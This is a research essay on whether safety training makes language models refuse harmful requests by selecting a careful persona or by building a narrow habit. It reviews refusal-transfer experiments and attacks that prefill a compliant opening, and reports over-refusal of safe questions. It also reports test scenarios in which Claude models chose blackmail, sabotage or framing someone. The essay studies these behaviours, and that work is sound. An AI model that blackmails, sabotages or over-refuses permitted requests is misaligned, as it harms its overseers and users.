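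The derivation also compares the optimal models for different values of β, whereas the experimenters followed single models through training. A run would pass through those optimal models if each step multiplied every response's probability by a small factor that depended only on its reward. Ordinary gradient steps also favour responses that are already common, so a run need not follow that path. The Bayesian reading does not explain why the line is still nearly straight.

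## Treating refusal as a trait of the assistant character

The log-odds formula treats each prompt separately, so it can't explain how training on some prompts changes refusals on others. A defender of the Bayesian reading can reply that the unknown to infer should be the assistant's character, not the response to each prompt. Ordinary text portrays many conscientious people who would refuse to help with a crime, even if sentences that refuse requests may be rare in it. If a base model can already write as such a person, training may only need to provide evidence that it should.

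### Refusal as a mixture of characters

Suppose the model's response to a prompt x depends on a hidden character c. Let P(c | x) be the probability that the model writes as that character, and ρ_c(x) the probability that the character refuses. The refusal prior is then a sum over characters:

$$p(x)=\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,\rho_c(x).$$

For example, a prior might contain two characters, a careful assistant with a probability of 2% that refuses 95% of harmful requests, and an indifferent writer with a probability of 98% that refuses 0.1%. The prior probability of refusing a harmful request is then 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.01998, or about 2%, and 0.019 of it comes from the careful assistant. Observing one refusal therefore raises the probability of the careful assistant to 0.019/0.01998, or about 95%. The probability of refusing a different harmful request becomes 0.951 × 0.95 + 0.049 × 0.001,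 or about 90%.

| Observed so far | Probability of the careful assistant | Probability of refusing a new harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 2% |
| One refusal | 95% | 90% |
| Two refusals | over 99.9% | 95% |
| One refusal and one harmful answer | 49% | 47% |

Under the log-odds formula, rewarding refusals of the first request would leave the probability of refusing the second at 2%. Raising it to 90% would add 6.1 to the log-odds, which at β = 0.1 requires a reward gap of 0.61 on that prompt too. The KL-penalised objective doesn't require the model to write as the same character on both prompts. The character account therefore adds an assumption about how networks learn, namely that training on one refusal works largely by making careful characters more likely everywhere.

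The refusal prior alone doesn't determine how far refusals spread to other requests. If every writer refused harmful requests at random 2% of the time, the prior would be the same, but seeing one refusal wouldn't help us predict the response to the next request.

A refusal can also be evidence for the wrong character. We can add an unhelpful writer who refuses 95% of all requests, with a prior probability of 1% taken from the indifferent writer, and assume that the other two characters refuse 1% of harmless requests. One observed refusal of a harmful request then raises the probability of refusing a harmless one from 2% to 31%. One helpful answer to a harmless question then lowers it to 3%, which is a reason to train on refusals and helpful answers together.

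These idealised calculations assume a few characters with fixed refusal rates, and that once we know the character, its answer to one request gives no further information about its answer to another. They also ignore the request itself as evidence about the character, although people ask for bomb recipes more on some websites than on others. The update is most realistic when the refusal is part of the text the model is continuing, because a perfect predictor would update on it in this way. A training step need not match this update, because its size depends on the learning rate and it can change how a character behaves as well as how likely that character is.

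### The conditioning view and the persona selection model

The character account is a narrow version of an older idea. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a pretrained model as a predictor of the world that produced its training text. A prompt conditions the prediction on some text having appeared. Supervised fine-tuning can do the same with more evidence than fits in a prompt, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can condition it indirectly, for example on the text being helpful. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a capable model simulates only a single author, because what people write depends on their surroundings, so their hidden variable is the state of the world, including the characters in it.

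Hubinger and colleagues call it "plausible, but uncertain" that RLHF produces a conditioned predictor of this kind. Training might instead repurpose the machinery the model uses to predict goal-directed people, so that it chooses the model's own outputs. Or training might find a goal-seeking system more easily than a predictor with a complicated condition built in. Even if RLHF does produce a conditioned predictor, the reward may not determine which condition the predictor learns. A reward for helpfulness fits both a helpful AI and an AI that pretends to be helpful, and a reward for refusing is ambiguous in the same way.

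Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three Anthropic researchers, propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They recommend predicting the effect of a training example by considering what sort of character would give that response to that prompt.

This rule explains some otherwise strange results. Models trained to write code with security flaws that users hadn't asked for went on to express a desire to harm people. Training a model to use archaic bird names led it to say that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. The training examples mentioned neither harming people nor the number of states, but a person who inserts unrequested security flaws is more likely to want to harm people, and a person who uses archaic bird names is more likely to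 say there are 38 states. When users in the training examples explicitly requested insecure code, the model did not become broadly malicious, because writing insecure code on request is little evidence of malice.

Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside models. In GPT-4o, a feature that strongly controls this kind of broad misbehaviour also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Another study found an "Assistant Axis" in chat models' activations, with the Assistant at one end near helpful professionals. It found the same axis in the base models.

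The researchers are unsure how complete the account is, and they think the claim that fine-tuning is simply conditioning is somewhat too strong, partly because of evidence about refusal. A small share of internal features, under 1% in one study, appear only after post-training, and these often relate to refusal. Refusal-like behaviour also appears when there is no assistant to portray. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, with no conversation around it, the model always changed the subject. They suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other text, but the mixture formula doesn't predict this, because a list of instructions has no assistant's turn in it.

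A model could also refuse by switching to a different character. Marks and colleagues imagine training a model to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a well-informed character who lies, or switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. The "incompetent refusals" of LLaMA 1 and Pythia might come from a similar switch to a character who doesn't know the answer. Rewarding these refusals would not necessarily select a careful character, because an ignorant character might still help with a harmful request that needs no expertise.

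### Do refusals of one harm spread to others?

In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this by leaving some kinds of harm out of training. They took 240 harmful requests from 18 of the 36 categories in a Chinese collection and 7 of the 13 in an English one, and built two datasets of almost equal length. The ordinary version combined plain refusals of these requests with 258 general conversations. For the role version, the language model Qwen3-Max wrote every response in the role of an honest, kind and principled person. It refused the same 240 requests, answered questions from personality tests and a survey of values, and responded to everyday situations based on those questions. The finished examples didn't include the description of the role.

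Before training, Gemma-2-2B gave harmful answers to 94% of AdvBench requests and Llama-3.1-8B to 86%. The table shows the results after training. For the second test, the researchers made each answer begin with an agreement to help.

| Base model and training data | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers after a compliant opening | Safe XSTest questions fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary | 16.7% | 65.1% | 24.4% |
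| Gemma-2-2B, role | 2.3% | 23.3% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 5.2% | 42.6% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, role | 0.6% | 16.5% | 54.0% |

Even training on ordinary refusals affected responses to requests outside the training data, but AdvBench probably covers many of the same kinds of harm, so the categories omitted from training are a stricter test. For Qwen2.5-3B on the Chinese collection, attacks that supplied a compliant opening succeeded 86% as often in the omitted categories as in the trained ones after ordinary training, and 55% as often after role training. These ratios suggest that protection extended beyond the trained categories, more so with the role, but the comparison leaves out the untrained model, so the omitted categories may have been harder to attack in the first place.

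The role version's advantage is what we would expect if its examples identified a careful character more clearly. But the advantage could also come from the reasons given in its refusals, which appealed to ethics and human dignity. Kim and Kim had already found that giving reasons reduces unnecessary refusals. Pang and colleagues didn't train a role version without refusals, which would have shown whether a good character is enough.

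The paper's own measure of character gives the account little support. This measure is the entropy of each model's answers to a different personality questionnaire, and it is lower when the model answers more decisively. Role training made Gemma-2-2B much safer without making its personality noticeably steadier. Average attack success across five tests fell from 74% to 2%, while entropy fell only from 1.04 to 1.00.

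The ordinary version is also a problem for the account. Its 258 helpful conversations should have made a character who refuses everything very unlikely, yet both models failed to answer most of the safe questions that looked dangerous. A learned reaction to alarming words explains this more easily than the choice of a careful character.

Role training was also less reliable in models that developers had already instruction-tuned. After a compliant opening, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave harmful answers 22.5% of the time before either kind of training, 17.2% after the ordinary kind and 28.6% after role training. Pang and colleagues suggest that such models already have settled behaviour that the new role has to displace.

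### Prompts and earlier turns

If a prompt can select a character, describing a careful assistant should raise refusals without any training. Consistent with this, Pythia 12B's refusals jumped when researchers added Vicuna's system prompt. The effect was weaker when Pang and colleagues put their role description in the system prompt of LRC-4B, a model distilled from an instruction-tuned one. Average attack success fell from 37.2% to 33.0%, whereas training on the role lowered it to 18.8%. A small RLHF run on the same model, using 1% of a standard safety dataset, left the rate at 37.4%. Many of these attacks included instructions that could compete with the role description.

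Earlier turns in a conversation also affect safety. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, gave seven models tools for jobs such as banking and email, then asked them to carry out 400 harmful tasks. Before each harmful task, the model completed between 0 and 20 ordinary ones with no safety content. Another model judged whether the agent had taken or intended to take the harmful action. With 20 earlier tasks, the share of safe outcomes rose in every model, from 5.7% to 57.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 82.9% to 91.8% in the largest Gemma 4 model tested. A single earlier task raised the share in Llama-3.1-8B to 38.8%.

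The researchers then replaced parts of the 20 earlier turns. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B, which acted safely about 24% of the time with no earlier turns.

| Earlier requests | Earlier responses | Safe outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 62% |
| Real | Agreement, such as "Sure, I can help" | 86% |
| Real | Random text | 80% |
| Random text | Real | 26% |
| Random text | Random text | 36% |
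| Empty | Empty | 57% |

Sun and colleagues suggest that the ordinary requests gradually activate an "agent persona". But the system prompt already described the agent's role before the first task. The mixture formula wouldn't predict such a large effect either, since a careful assistant and an indifferent one would both check an account balance. If the model were inferring the agent's character, the agent's own responses should be the best evidence, but replacing them with random text made Llama-3.3-70B safer.

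The results fit Hubinger and colleagues' broader version somewhat better, because a series of routine requests could indicate a workplace where an agent would be careful. But that version doesn't explain why adding 20 empty turns raised safe outcomes to 57% in this model, or why it lowered them from 60% to 50% in Qwen3-30B. Some of the gain from replaced responses may have come from agents failing to carry out the harmful task rather than from caution, since agents with such a history also became worse at ordinary tool use.

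### How far character training carries

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested the wider effects of training on good behaviour, though it measured an AI's own misconduct rather than refusals of users' requests. It placed Claude models in fictional situations where they could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, which had been enough for chat, but the models still misbehaved when they could act through tools. If training had simply selected a careful character in conversation, that character should have remained careful with tools, so the simplest character account fails here.

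The researchers' explanation still involves characters. They think that where safety training covered too little, the model fell back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI in such a story would do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Its safety training therefore seems partly tied to the character named Claude, although misbehaviour was still common under that name.

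They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant never took the bad option in situations very similar to the test. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Literal Bayesian conditioning would have reduced it much more. Even if a careless character behaves well 78% of the time, each good response favours a character who always behaves well by a factor of 1/0.78, or 1.28, and twenty such responses favour that character by more than 100 to 1. Simple habit learning doesn't explain the small drop well either, since the examples closely resembled the test.

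Responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues reached the same level with a much smaller dataset in which users asked for advice on their own ethical dilemmas, so the model had no decision of its own to make. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, as the rate was 19% when they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of its character.

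In another experiment, fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, together with documents about that written account, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is some of the best evidence for the character account, because neither the advice nor the stories showed the model what to do in the test. The benefit of the documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

By contrast, Lindsey (2026), who also co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from Kutasov and colleagues. They tried many datasets and found some that worked widely, which shows that broad transfer is possible but not that a typical set of refusals will produce it.

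### Telling a character from a habit

Refusal could spread to new requests whether it is a character trait or a habit, because a habit can also spread between prompts that the model represents similarly. The two accounts differ more clearly in which behaviours they predict will change together.

One test that needs no training is to sample conversations from a base model in which a user makes two unrelated harmful requests, and count how often the same speaker refuses both. In the two-character example, the speaker refuses both 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.04% if the refusals were independent. But models tend to repeat what they have just written, which could make the second refusal more likely. A better test would replace the first refusal with another sign of good character, such as returning a lost wallet, because repetition could not explain an increase in refusals of the later request.

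A second test would train a base model on examples of honesty, kindness and sound advice, but no refusals. If this training selects a careful character, the model should refuse harmful requests more often, but if refusal is a separate habit, it should not, because the data contain no examples of refusing. The reverse experiment would train only on refusals, then check whether the model also gave more honest advice about, for example, an accidental overpayment.

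The insecure-code experiments suggest a third test. Researchers could train two models on the same refusals, but include an explicit instruction to refuse in one model's prompts. Obeying an instruction is weak evidence of a careful character, so that model should refuse less often when the instruction is absent. A habit of refusing might also depend on the instruction, so it would be more informative to measure whether the model trained without the instruction also becomes more honest and gives better advice.

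In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how an assistant should behave before giving them any alignment examples. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the documents. The same design could be applied to refusals. One set of documents could describe an assistant that declines because it cares about possible victims, and another an assistant that declines because its employer has banned certain topics. After training on the same refusals, both models would receive a harmful request on a topic that no employer had banned. If only the first model refused, the training refusals alone could not explain the difference.
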